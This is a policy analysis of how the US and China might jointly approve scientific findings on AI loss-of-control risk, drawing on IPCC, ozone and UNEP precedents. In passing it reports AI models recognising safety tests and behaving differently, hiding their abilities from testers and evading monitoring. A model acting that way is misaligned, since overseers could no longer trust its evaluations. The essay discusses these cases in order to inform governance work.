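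In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the US academies of sciences and medicine, and Britain's Royal Society held a three-day summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organizing committee supported basic research with proper oversight. It also said that clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible at that stage, a position that the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled. The Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015) reports that the academies' presidents welcomed the committee's call for them to keep leading the discussion. BioCentury's *A meeting about a meeting* (2015) was more critical, noting that the organizers had recommended no ban and set no standards or timeline.

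Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. The summit statement gave regulators and scientists a clear position to cite against him, but it had no legal force, and he had ignored it. An AI laboratory could ignore an academy finding just as easily, which is one reason to seek government approval.

The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries have so far had even less official effect. Brookings states that none of its definitions is official. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), the student essayist Yaqi Li points out that the glossaries have no channel into the work of the American standards agency, and proposes a liaison between the dialogue's experts and standards bodies in both countries. Academies conducting official studies could provide that channel by adopting the definitions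 in their mandates.

### Reviews by government testers

The governments could instead ask the organizations that test AI models to write the two reviews. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would be the American author. It has tested models directly, so it knows where the methods fail. The White House would still have to approve the findings, but it would find it hard to dismiss CAISI as an outsider because CAISI is part of the government.

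China has no equally obvious body to write its study. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that China's AI Safety and Development Association, the network of institutes that does no testing of its own, exists mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government. They considered its leaders' claims of government support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. The network's loose structure lets the government avoid favoring one institution over the others, but it would have to choose one for a mirrored study.

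The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology looks like the best candidate because it has direct government ties and already evaluates models. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have done similar work. Singer and colleagues noted that Chinese evaluations cover both catastrophic risks, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals, and outputs that could harm the national image, and that the quality of the evaluations is sometimes unclear. The two reviews would have to leave out the second kind of test to use the same definition of safety.

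Testers would also be judging their own work. If CAISI's methods missed a model that hid its abilities, CAISI would have trouble noticing the mistake. Officials could suppress its review more easily than an academy report, too. The testers would be more useful supplying evidence. As in the bilateral group, each country would test its own models on agreed tasks, but the testers would give the results to their academy, which would decide how much the results prove.

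## The case for splitting the work or dropping formal approval

Each of the four venues is strong where another is weak, so the work could be split, with scientists writing the assessment in one venue and governments approving parts of it in another. A more radical option is to publish what scientists agree on without asking governments for approval.

### Requirements that conflict

The fullest argument for dividing the work came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, concluded that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. They saw conflicts over three choices:

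- **Scope.** A report on advanced AI alone would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, possibly including China and France. A broad report would take longer and give governments more to argue about.
- **Evidence.** Peer-reviewed research is the safest basis for a finding, but much of the newest evidence is private company data, and companies choose what to share.
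- **Authorship.** Scientists working alone can move fast. Officials who help with the drafting are more likely to accept the result, but they can also slow it down and weaken it.

Pouget and colleagues thought politics would do the most damage where the science was least certain, such as in estimating the likelihood of future scenarios. Any finding on the probability of loss of control would face that problem.

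The conflict over scope recurred in 2026, in the consultations before the UN's Dialogue. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

### A slow report and a fast one

Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would produce one over several years, with governments deeply involved, and it would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. They modeled it on the IPCC, whose reports typically take five to seven years. They accepted the delay because officials who negotiate a text get to know the science and one another, and become more willing to act. They thought a lighter role for governments, like the one in the UN radiation committee, would suit AI less well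 because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

The other report would come out at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text. Governments might endorse the questions but would not edit the answers, so the academics would be freer to write about forecasts and scenarios. Trusted intermediaries, such as government AI safety institutes, could collect company data and remove commercial secrets before passing it on.

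This faster report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates, and warned that the ratings were only a first indication:

| Candidate host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
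| International Science Council, a body of scientific organizations | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The last column matters most for an assessment that China has to accept. China does not belong to the OECD, and in 2024 it was unclear whether the network would welcome a Chinese institute. The International Science Council would be politically easier, but it often raises money project by project and might have less influence with companies.

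Pouget and colleagues wanted limited links between the two reports. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input, and the two teams could share some advisers. But if the scientists writing the yearly report had to wait for a UN negotiation before publishing, a diplomatic delay would delay their report too, and they might feel pressure to make their findings match the UN's. The UN also should not rely on the yearly report alone, because countries with little part in writing it might then reject both reports.

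### What was built instead

There are now two reports, but the governments did not divide the work as Pouget and colleagues had advised. The UN Panel writes yearly reports without government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. They added that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

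The Safety Report has stayed closer to the plan. It is still independent and focused on advanced AI, and Britain kept it going after the first edition, as proposed, but it still lacks a permanent host. One candidate, the network of safety institutes, has since changed its focus. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and said it would concentrate on methods for testing and evaluation, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

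The UN Panel and the Safety Report are also uncomfortably close, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Sharing a few advisers would spread knowledge between them, but because they share a leader, a government that distrusts him has a reason to dismiss both. The slow half of the plan, in which governments work through the science and commit to it, does not exist anywhere.

### Adoption by reference

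For a US–China assessment, only two governments need to supply that missing half, and they already have the SI Dialogue. Independent scientists could write the report, and the dialogue could then adopt a few of its findings by reference, meaning that officials would accept findings by pointing to the published text instead of writing their own version. This applies Pouget and colleagues' division of labor to two countries, though they did not propose it themselves.

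The procedure would resemble the paired statements suggested for the UN Panel's findings, except that the dialogue would adopt a single text listing the findings that both governments accept. They would first have to give the dialogue authority to do so. The result might look like this:

This example is invented, and neither the agreement nor the report it cites exists. The United States and China accept three findings of *Loss of Control: A Scientific Update*, edition of 1 March 2027, as written. Finding 2 is that some AI models can recognize safety tests and behave differently during them. Finding 5 is that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which can make the oversight harder for people to verify. Finding 7 is that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Neither government takes a position here on the other findings. This acceptance creates no duty to act,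 and it ends on 1 March 2028 unless both governments renew it.

The edition date prevents a later revision from changing what the governments accepted. The words "as its authors wrote them" rule out edits, so the governments have less to bargain over. The danger of bargaining led MacCarthy and Schonander to propose an exchange of information with no negotiation.

Findings 2 and 5 are realistic. They restate points from Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which researchers from both countries helped to write. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, provided one piece of evidence for finding 2. It found that the outputs of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the results could not offer reliable evidence of its alignment, meaning whether it had the goals its developers intended.

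The example also shows what can go wrong. Finding 7 commits the governments to almost nothing. Finding 2 might alarm readers who saw it on its own, so the scientists would have to put the main caveat into each finding.

A government might even refuse to name the source. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the United States reportedly insisted before the 2025 summit that the joint statement mention neither existential risk nor the United Nations. A government could reject a finding from the UN Panel just because citing it would mean naming the UN. Officials could copy the finding without naming the report, but then nothing would stop them from editing the wording.

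Adoption by reference requires less of the two governments than any other form of joint approval, so they are more likely to join. The scientists can publish quickly as long as they never wait for the dialogue, but approval would still take as long as the slower government wanted. The governments could not weaken the wording of the findings, but they could make a worrying report look reassuring by adopting only three mild findings out of ten. The plan would also lose some legitimacy abroad, because other countries would have no say in which findings were adopted.

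### Consensus without governments

Even a list of three findings needs two governments to agree. Some researchers would rather leave the governments out, and they can point to a proposal that predates both the Safety Report and the UN Panel. Days before the Bletchley summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel inspired by the IPCC but with as little political entanglement as possible. The group behind it included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Anthropic's Amodei.

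Their panel would have had stable independent funding and no power to make policy. It would have protected companies' intellectual property so that developers felt able to share detailed information, and estimated when AI might reach particular technological milestones. The design principles did not include government approval. The group left how to win "broad international buy-in" for later discussion, and this has proved to be the main difficulty.

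In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), a researcher at Stanford, proposed giving the job to NeurIPS, the leading yearly conference of AI researchers, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguished between gathering evidence and forming a consensus about it, and argued that the Safety Report does the first well but no institution does the second. Bommasani set the UN Panel aside because its function was still unclear and Trump's remarks at the UN had put its role in doubt.

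The proposal has three pilots. A standing working group would discuss disputed questions all year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite papers that help build consensus, such as surveys of expert opinion and analyses of why studies conflict. In the third pilot, the conference would stage debates on unsettled questions and survey researchers before and after the event to measure how much they agreed. Bommasani suggested starting with technical questions that delay policy, such as which model tests are trustworthy and whether the computing power used in training is a good proxy for risk.

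Many researchers would object that policy is not the conference's business. Bommasani replied that peer review already helps to form scientific consensus, and that the conference's scope has always expanded. Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answered that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to measure. This answer works better for tests than for loss of control. Bommasani acknowledged that a search for consensus can leave out extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

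### What scientists have already agreed

American and Chinese scientists have been signing joint statements since 2023 without waiting for a panel. That year Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The group has met five times. In Beijing in March 2024 it proposed red lines that AI should not cross and compared the cooperation needed to the efforts to avert nuclear war, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. In Venice that September it asked states to prepare for emergencies and support research on verification, as its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) records.

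The latest declaration, from London, took three days to draft. The signatories warned that non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Anyone will be able to check that forecast by mid-2027, but these declarations are mainly calls for action rather than assessments.

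The Singapore Consensus comes closer to an assessment. In April 2025, Singapore's government held a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. Max Tegmark of MIT, who contributed to the text, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The organizers circulated a draft for comment and published the consensus less than two weeks after the conference.

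A second exchange in May 2026 produced the updated version that Casper and colleagues published in July. Some contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others came from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which had reviewers on the Safety Report. But the participants mostly agreed on what to study, which is easier than agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They argued that competitors can share some safety research without giving up much, just as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

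### Texts that governments can ignore

An objection to dropping formal approval is that a government can ignore a text it never agreed to. The scientists proposed red lines in Beijing two and a half years before the September 2026 agreement, which contains none. Pouget and colleagues gave an older example from Antarctica, where an international scientific committee has produced robust findings on climate change, but governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

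Approval at least makes it harder for governments to reopen arguments about the content. Bommasani noted that once governments endorse an IPCC summary, they are not supposed to renegotiate its content in the UN climate talks. The conference proposal borrows much from the IPCC but has no equivalent of this endorsement.

Scientists have some informal influence, at least in China. Yao and Xue Lan, both on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee in 2026, help lead China's AI Safety and Development Association, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They can take findings to officials in person. The American side looks weaker, since the list of contributors in Singapore includes two researchers from the state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology but nobody from a US government agency.

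Dropping formal approval is the fastest option, and it prevents officials from diluting the text, although scientists may still soften it to agree among themselves. It also doesn't depend on either government's willingness to join, because neither is asked. But the assessment would lose legitimacy with both governments, and it would not serve the main purpose of a jointly approved assessment, because neither government would learn what the other accepts.

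Several scientific texts could make this worse. Pouget and colleagues wanted institutions to work in parallel, but Bommasani warned that parallel efforts to form a consensus can fragment it. With declarations from London, priorities from Singapore and perhaps survey results from a conference, each government could cite whichever text suited it. Scientists could limit the damage by using the same definitions and numbering their findings in English and Chinese. The two governments could then adopt those findings by reference if they later changed their minds about approval.

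## Does government approval weaken the findings?

The case for dropping formal approval rests largely on the belief that governments damage a text when they approve it. Climate science is the best place to test this, because governments have approved its summaries for more than three decades and researchers can compare the drafts with the final versions.

Officials can dilute a finding by softening its wording, so that "will" becomes "may", or they can delete it. They can also add a qualification, such as "in laboratory tests", which may mislead readers or may make the sentence more accurate. Experience with climate assessments suggests that deletion does the most serious harm and is concentrated in a few subjects where governments have something to lose in a negotiation.

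### How the IPCC approves a summary

IPCC scientists complete a full report, which can exceed 1,000 pages, and draft a short summary of it. Governments send written comments on the draft, and the scientists revise it. Government delegates then meet the scientists for several days and go through the summary sentence by sentence until nobody objects. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) describe these steps in detail in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. The IPCC uses the word "approval" only for this review of the summary, and "acceptance" for the full report, which delegates do not edit line by line (IPCC, 2018).

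The scientists' main protection is a rule that the summary must be consistent with the full report. The scientists who chair the session introduce the changes, so a delegate has to persuade them that the report supports the new wording. They can refuse a change that contradicts the report, but they cannot make delegates accept a sentence just because it is true. Chris Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate impacts, said that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out (Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014)).

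One example is the April 2014 session in Berlin on ways of cutting emissions. The scientists had received more than 38,000 comments from experts and governments, and 107 countries sent delegates, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). An early argument was about a sentence that called climate change a "global commons" problem. The American delegation warned that readers might not understand the term, and several countries offered wording without it. One of the scientists defended the term and supported a Swiss proposal to define it in the glossary.

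Saudi Arabia, with China's support, also wanted the introduction to state that the report did not recommend particular goals. Switzerland thought this was unnecessary. The chair settled the disagreement with a sentence saying that the report assessed options without recommending any. This qualification was harmless because it changed none of the findings about the climate.

### What eight summaries gained and lost

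Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight IPCC summaries, four from the 2007 assessment and four from the 2013–14 assessment. All eight became longer, by 17 to 53 percent. If governments had wanted to suppress the science, they would presumably have shortened the summaries.

Mach and colleagues classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on climate impacts by purpose, assigning each up to two. The scientists who wrote the summary had made 598 of the changes before the approval session, in response to written comments. The other 288 came during the session.

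| Purpose of the change | Share before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigor | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

Changes to how heavily a finding was qualified were therefore uncommon, even with delegates present. But changes coded as "emphasis and balance", the largest category during the session, could also have softened findings. The coding shows why the scientists thought they had made a change, not whether the change weakened the finding. Field was one of the study's four authors and had co-chaired the group that produced this summary, so he was partly judging his own work. He has called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports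 Communicate Effectively?*.

There is some evidence that approval improves clarity, but it is mixed. Four of the eight summaries became easier to read on a standard measure based on word and sentence length, and four did not. Most linked their ideas more explicitly than before, which helps non-specialists but can make sentences longer.

Some sensitive findings got more space during approval. The 2013 summary on the physical science included a carbon budget, which ties warming to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the references to cumulative emissions, and delegates reportedly approved this part last, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of the carbon budget's history. The scientists had heard about the resistance beforehand and prepared their chapter for it. The finding stayed in the summary, and the text on it grew from 145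 words to 275.

Two of the eight summaries lost a lot of text. In the 2007 summary on impacts, the revisions removed 47 words for every 100 they added, and in the 2014 summary on cutting emissions they removed 33. In the other six, they removed between 7 and 17. The two heavily cut summaries came out of unusually tense sessions. At the 2014 session, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

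### The missing figures of 2014

The best-known deletion happened at the Berlin session. The draft summary grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Rich countries had emitted the most since the industrial revolution, but their emissions had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries were growing fast. Each point was awkward for some governments, because the next year's climate talks in Paris would decide what each country had to do.

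Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* relays an account of how the argument ended from the philosopher John Broome, who helped write the report. Saudi Arabia wanted every reference to income groups removed, and other reports suggest that China supported it. Many countries strongly opposed the deletion, but keeping the references required a consensus. Delegates were still rejecting compromises at 4:15 in the morning, and they were exhausted when they finally approved the section without the income groups. The summary lost three figures and ten panels from other figures, all showing emissions by region or income group.

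*IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) reviewed three responses that *Science* published that July. David Victor and two colleagues complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists considered robust. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, wrote that the summary remained credible and that the scientists had kept it consistent with the full report. Navroz Dubash and his co-authors wanted to keep approval because it distinguishes the IPCC's work from any number of technical reports. They thought shielding the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy, according to SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*.

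All three positions fit the facts. The deleted material remained available in the full report, and nothing in the approved summary was false. But people who read only the summary could not have known that anything was missing. Victor saw no way to fix this. He told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies that need consensus handle politically difficult topics very badly, and that the public should look more to national assessments.

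Another author, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, had asked in April whether the approval process was broken. He later stressed that he was criticizing only its effect on the section about international cooperation (Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*). The process did the most damage to material that compared countries or described how they should work together, the subjects their diplomats were about to negotiate.

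An AI assessment could include a chart of serious incidents by the developer's nationality. The chart would be good science, but the governments would probably not approve it. In the autumn of 2026 it would have shown two well-known cases, both from American companies. A finding about how all frontier models behave is much more likely to be approved, because neither government can read it as favoring the other.

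### Caution among the scientists

A text can also lose strength before any delegate sees it. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) analyzed 3,646 written comments that governments sent on the IPCC's 2022 summary about cutting emissions, and checked whether the scientists had changed the text in response. The scientists acted on 31 percent of the comments, and 8 percent led to a deletion. The 31 percent is a generous count because it includes any change that addressed a comment, and many of the changes were surely improvements. For example, one American comment led the scientists to explain why wind turbines produce more electricity than solar panels of the same capacity.

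Crippa and Bayer then compared each government's country with the nationalities of the scientists responsible for the passage. When about a third of the team were academics working in the commenting country, the scientists were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to act on its comment. They found no clear effect for authors employed outside research, including those in government ministries. Crippa and Bayer therefore attribute the effect to career incentives, such as appointments and research funding, rather than direct pressure.

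A survey experiment did not reproduce the effect. IPCC authors saw invented comments attributed to randomly chosen governments and were no more likely to accept those attributed to their own, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest preference. The original result should still worry anyone designing a bilateral group, because half its members would work in each country, a higher share than most IPCC teams have from any one country.

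Scientists may lean towards caution even when they are not thinking about any government. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier climate projections with what had happened since, and argued that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought that professional norms of restraint made researchers more afraid of exaggerating a danger than of understating it. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of an IPCC lead author, suggests that repeated rounds of critical comments may also lead scientists to avoid clear statements.

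The UN Panel's co-chair described something similar when she called its first report the floor of the members' concern. No government had approved that text, so removing approval would not remove caution. It is also hard to tell how much caution about loss of control is too much, because there is no record of AI disasters to show whether earlier warnings were too mild. Climate scientists, by contrast, can check old projections against measured temperatures.

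### A summary that failed and a treaty that needs none

Governments sometimes fail to approve anything. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a very large assessment, the *Global Environment Outlook*, about every five years. Governments reviewed drafts of the seventh edition's summary twice, then met in Nairobi in late October 2025 to approve it line by line. After five days they had no agreement. UNEP said this had never happened before, according to AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025).

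Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to minutes that AFP saw. Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and harmful subsidies. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said the American delegation had been quiet and spoke against the text only at the very end.

UNEP published the full *Global Environment Outlook 7* (2025) anyway on 9 December, with the scientists' own executive summary in place of a government-approved one. The dispute did not weaken the summary, which calls for an end to environmentally harmful subsidies worth about $1.5 trillion a year, one of the subjects on which the governments had disagreed. But UNEP states in a notice at the front of the summary that it accepts no responsibility for the summary's accuracy or completeness.

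The report also lost official standing. The scientists had kept their findings at full strength, but governments then found it easy to set them aside. At UNEP's assembly that December, ministers welcomed the report's launch in their declaration, but delegates could not agree on how to mention it in their decision on UNEP's strategy for 2026–2029, so they left it out (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025)).

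The ozone assessments avoid this problem. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, governments consult panels of experts at least every four years. The governments set the questions, but the scientists write the assessment, have other scientists review it and publish it with their own summary, which no government has to approve. Their findings can be very specific. In 2022 they projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level in about 2066 if countries kept to the treaty. Governments have used these assessments to tighten the treaty several times.

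The ozone scientists do not need governments to approve their findings because the treaty commits governments to take their work into account. The SI Dialogue contains no such commitment. The United States and China could copy part of the ozone design by agreeing in advance to discuss each finding of an independent report. But they would still not have told each other which findings they accepted, and getting them to do so is the main reason for wanting joint approval.

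### Two vetoes instead of 195

With only two governments in the room, it might seem obvious that more of the text would survive. Simple arithmetic shows that this depends on how difficult the two are. If each of *n* governments passes a sentence with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the sentence survives with probability *p*ⁿ:

- Two governments that each pass 80 percent of sentences: 0.8² = 0.64, so 64 percent survive.
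- 195 governments that each pass 99.9 percent of sentences: 0.999¹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.82, so about 82 percent survive.

Together, the two difficult governments would block twice as many sentences as the 195 easy ones. To block only as many as the 195 do, each of the two would have to approve about 91 percent of sentences. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either government would object to findings about AI.

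Objections are independent if one government's objection to a sentence doesn't change the chance that another will object to it. In practice, they usually aren't independent. At the Berlin session, delegations openly supported one another's objections. Suppose Washington and Beijing each reject 20 percent of a text. If they reject the same sentences, perhaps because both dislike any hint of outside inspection, 80 percent survives. If they reject entirely different sentences, because each strikes out whatever embarrasses it, only 60 percent survives. Rivals could easily end up near 60 percent.

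The formula also treats every sentence as equally important, so a government could reject the two findings that mattered, approve all the background, and still have a high pass rate. Officials often reword a sentence instead of rejecting it, so more sentences would survive than the formula predicts, but fewer would survive unchanged.

Both governments have used their vetoes before. China opposed the carbon budget in 2013, and the United States helped defeat the environmental summary in 2025. In a group of two, each could also drop an objection in return for the removal of a finding it disliked, and no other country would be there to protest. But neither could stay quiet until the end and let another country take the blame.

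### One sentence under three procedures

The UN Panel wrote in its July 2026 report that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Each of the three approval procedures proposed for the Safety Report would treat this statement differently. The events in this table, including the officials' objections, are hypothetical.

| Procedure | What the officials and writers do | What readers see |
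|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval | An American official points out that no complex software comes with such a guarantee. A Chinese official wants to limit the sentence to agents "without adequate supervision". The writers accept the American point. They refuse the Chinese one, because they have no evidence that supervision provides a guarantee. | "As with other complex software, there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will always follow instructions." Both governments approve it. |
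| Whole-text approval | The writers keep their sentence. China approves the text. The United States declines it because of another finding, on how few companies own the largest computing clusters. | The original sentence, with China's approval only. |
| Recorded reservations | China accepts the sentence. The United States declines it and explains that the finding does not separate AI agents from other software. | The original sentence, with China's acceptance and the American objection beside it. |

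The line-by-line version is softer, since failing to "always follow" instructions sounds less serious than violating them. It also adds a qualification that is true but may reassure readers too much. A spreadsheet can contain errors, but it does not detect a test and change its behavior. The writers' veto would not have helped much here, because the writers could hardly call the American point false.

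Yet this is the only version that both governments approved. Whether approval justified weakening the finding depends on how the finding is used. Officials who wanted a basis for an incident channel could use the weaker sentence, because it still allows for the possibility that agents may not do as they are told. Researchers would learn more from the American reservation, which amounts to a request for evidence comparing AI agents with ordinary software.

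Numbers would make the sentence harder to soften. The IPCC attaches a level of confidence to its findings and, where it can, a probability on a fixed scale, so an official who wants a weaker claim has to argue for a different rating. AI has no equivalent yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the best methods for modeling AI risk. The usual techniques from nuclear and aerospace engineering assume that experts can list the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose model. The assessment's writers could at least give counts, such as how many of the models tested had evaded monitoring. A count would leave less room for bargaining than the experts of 1958 had over their seismic stations.

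### The venues ranked by exposure

Government approval would be most likely to weaken the findings of the bilateral expert group. The two governments would choose its members and approve its draft, and readers would have no earlier public version to compare with the final one. Its writers' careers would also depend more directly on the two governments than those of writers at the other venues.

Parallel academy studies come next, mainly because the Chinese team would work under Party oversight and hope for a leader's endorsement. Those pressures would influence the findings well before the two academies met to compare them. The note on where the studies agree would then include only findings that remained in both.

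The UN Panel is safer so long as governments respond to its findings without editing them. The main risk is then that its 40 members, who need a broad consensus, will be too cautious. If all UN members had to negotiate a summary, the Panel would become the most exposed of the four venues, because many governments would raise objections unrelated to loss of control.

The Safety Report with recorded reservations is the venue where government approval is least likely to weaken the findings. Its chair has the final say over the wording, and the writers could publish their findings before either government responded. Requiring governments to approve the text line by line would remove much of this protection.

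### Which safeguards help

Any procedure that lets officials propose wording needs to give the authors a veto. The veto works best when the summary is based on a detailed report, because the authors can then point to a page that contradicts a proposed change. It protects readers from false statements but not from omissions, and the scientists in Berlin could not keep their figures in the summary even though they had a veto.

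Publishing drafts is the best way to keep findings from being deleted unnoticed. Anyone could compare the Berlin summary with the full report, so the missing material became a public dispute within days. Whoever writes an AI assessment should publish its numbered findings before officials see them, or at the same time. If the findings are published only after a round of private comments, the public draft will already include the kinds of changes that Crippa and Bayer counted.

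Recorded dissent can do more than either, because it gives an objecting government an alternative to blocking a finding. The IPCC's rules already allow it. A footnote in the 2007 summary on cutting emissions records that Austria could not agree with a statement on nuclear power. A similar footnote in 2014 could have kept the income groups in the summary, but Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting them. The safeguard is therefore reliable only if governments can record their dissent but cannot block the finding.

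The effect of a fixed deadline depends on what happens when time runs out. In Berlin, the deadline favored the country that wanted a deletion, because removing the passage was the quickest way to finish. In Nairobi, time ran out without an approved summary. An AI assessment should present any finding still unresolved at the deadline in the writers' wording, with a note that one or both governments did not accept it. A government that wanted a change would then have to argue for it before the deadline.

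The writers should also set the publication date themselves, because an authors' veto is of little use to scientists who do not know when their report will come out. IPCC members have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when its next set of reports should appear, and they put the question off again in early December 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

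## Would both governments take part?

These safeguards matter only if both governments take part. Both have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has said whether it would approve a written finding about them. The best available evidence is how each has responded to earlier offers and what it has asked of the other.

### The vote against the UN Panel

When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia, according to Newsday. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel and objected only to the expert nominated by Russia.

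The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, cited sovereignty and objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes her as saying that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate".

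Most of this is an objection to regulation, which the Panel has no power to carry out or even recommend. An American official could accept a Panel finding on loss of control without endorsing UN rules. But Lovelace named the Panel itself as part of the overreach, so accepting a finding would look like a reversal. The vote also fits a wider pattern. In January 2026, Trump had ordered the United States out of 66 international organizations, including the IPCC.

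### Talking about risks without slowing down

In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated the objection to global rules but also said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes.

Bessent has taken the same two positions. On 8 September he rejected a halt to development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." About a week later he said the United States was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks", covering both open- and closed-weight models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The two remarks are compatible, because governments can discuss a danger without agreeing to slow development.

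But his argument against a pause depends on a prediction about China, which would be harder to defend if Beijing publicly approved a finding that hasty development is dangerous. An administration that wants to keep racing might therefore want to avoid such a finding.

The Trump administration is more willing to talk than it was in 2025. Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden official, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President JD Vance and others had openly mocked AI safety. Gewirtz linked the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, the government has since used export controls to keep Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI has agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Officials did this under a licensing arrangement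 whose rules they have not published. They evidently accept that some models are dangerous, but so far they have preferred to act on that belief in private.

### American law on joint technical work

Joint research would most naturally fall under the US–China science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979. In December 2024, the governments renewed it for five years, starting from that August, but limited it to basic research (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*).

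Whether the renewed science pact excludes AI work depends on the kind of work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes the State Department as saying, "This Agreement does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies." That sentence does not name AI, but the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* and Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, both count AI among the excluded technologies, and it would be hard to argue otherwise. However, the exclusion concerns development, and experts who read existing studies and judge what they show are not developing anything. A cautious government lawyer might object that laboratories use test results to improve their models.

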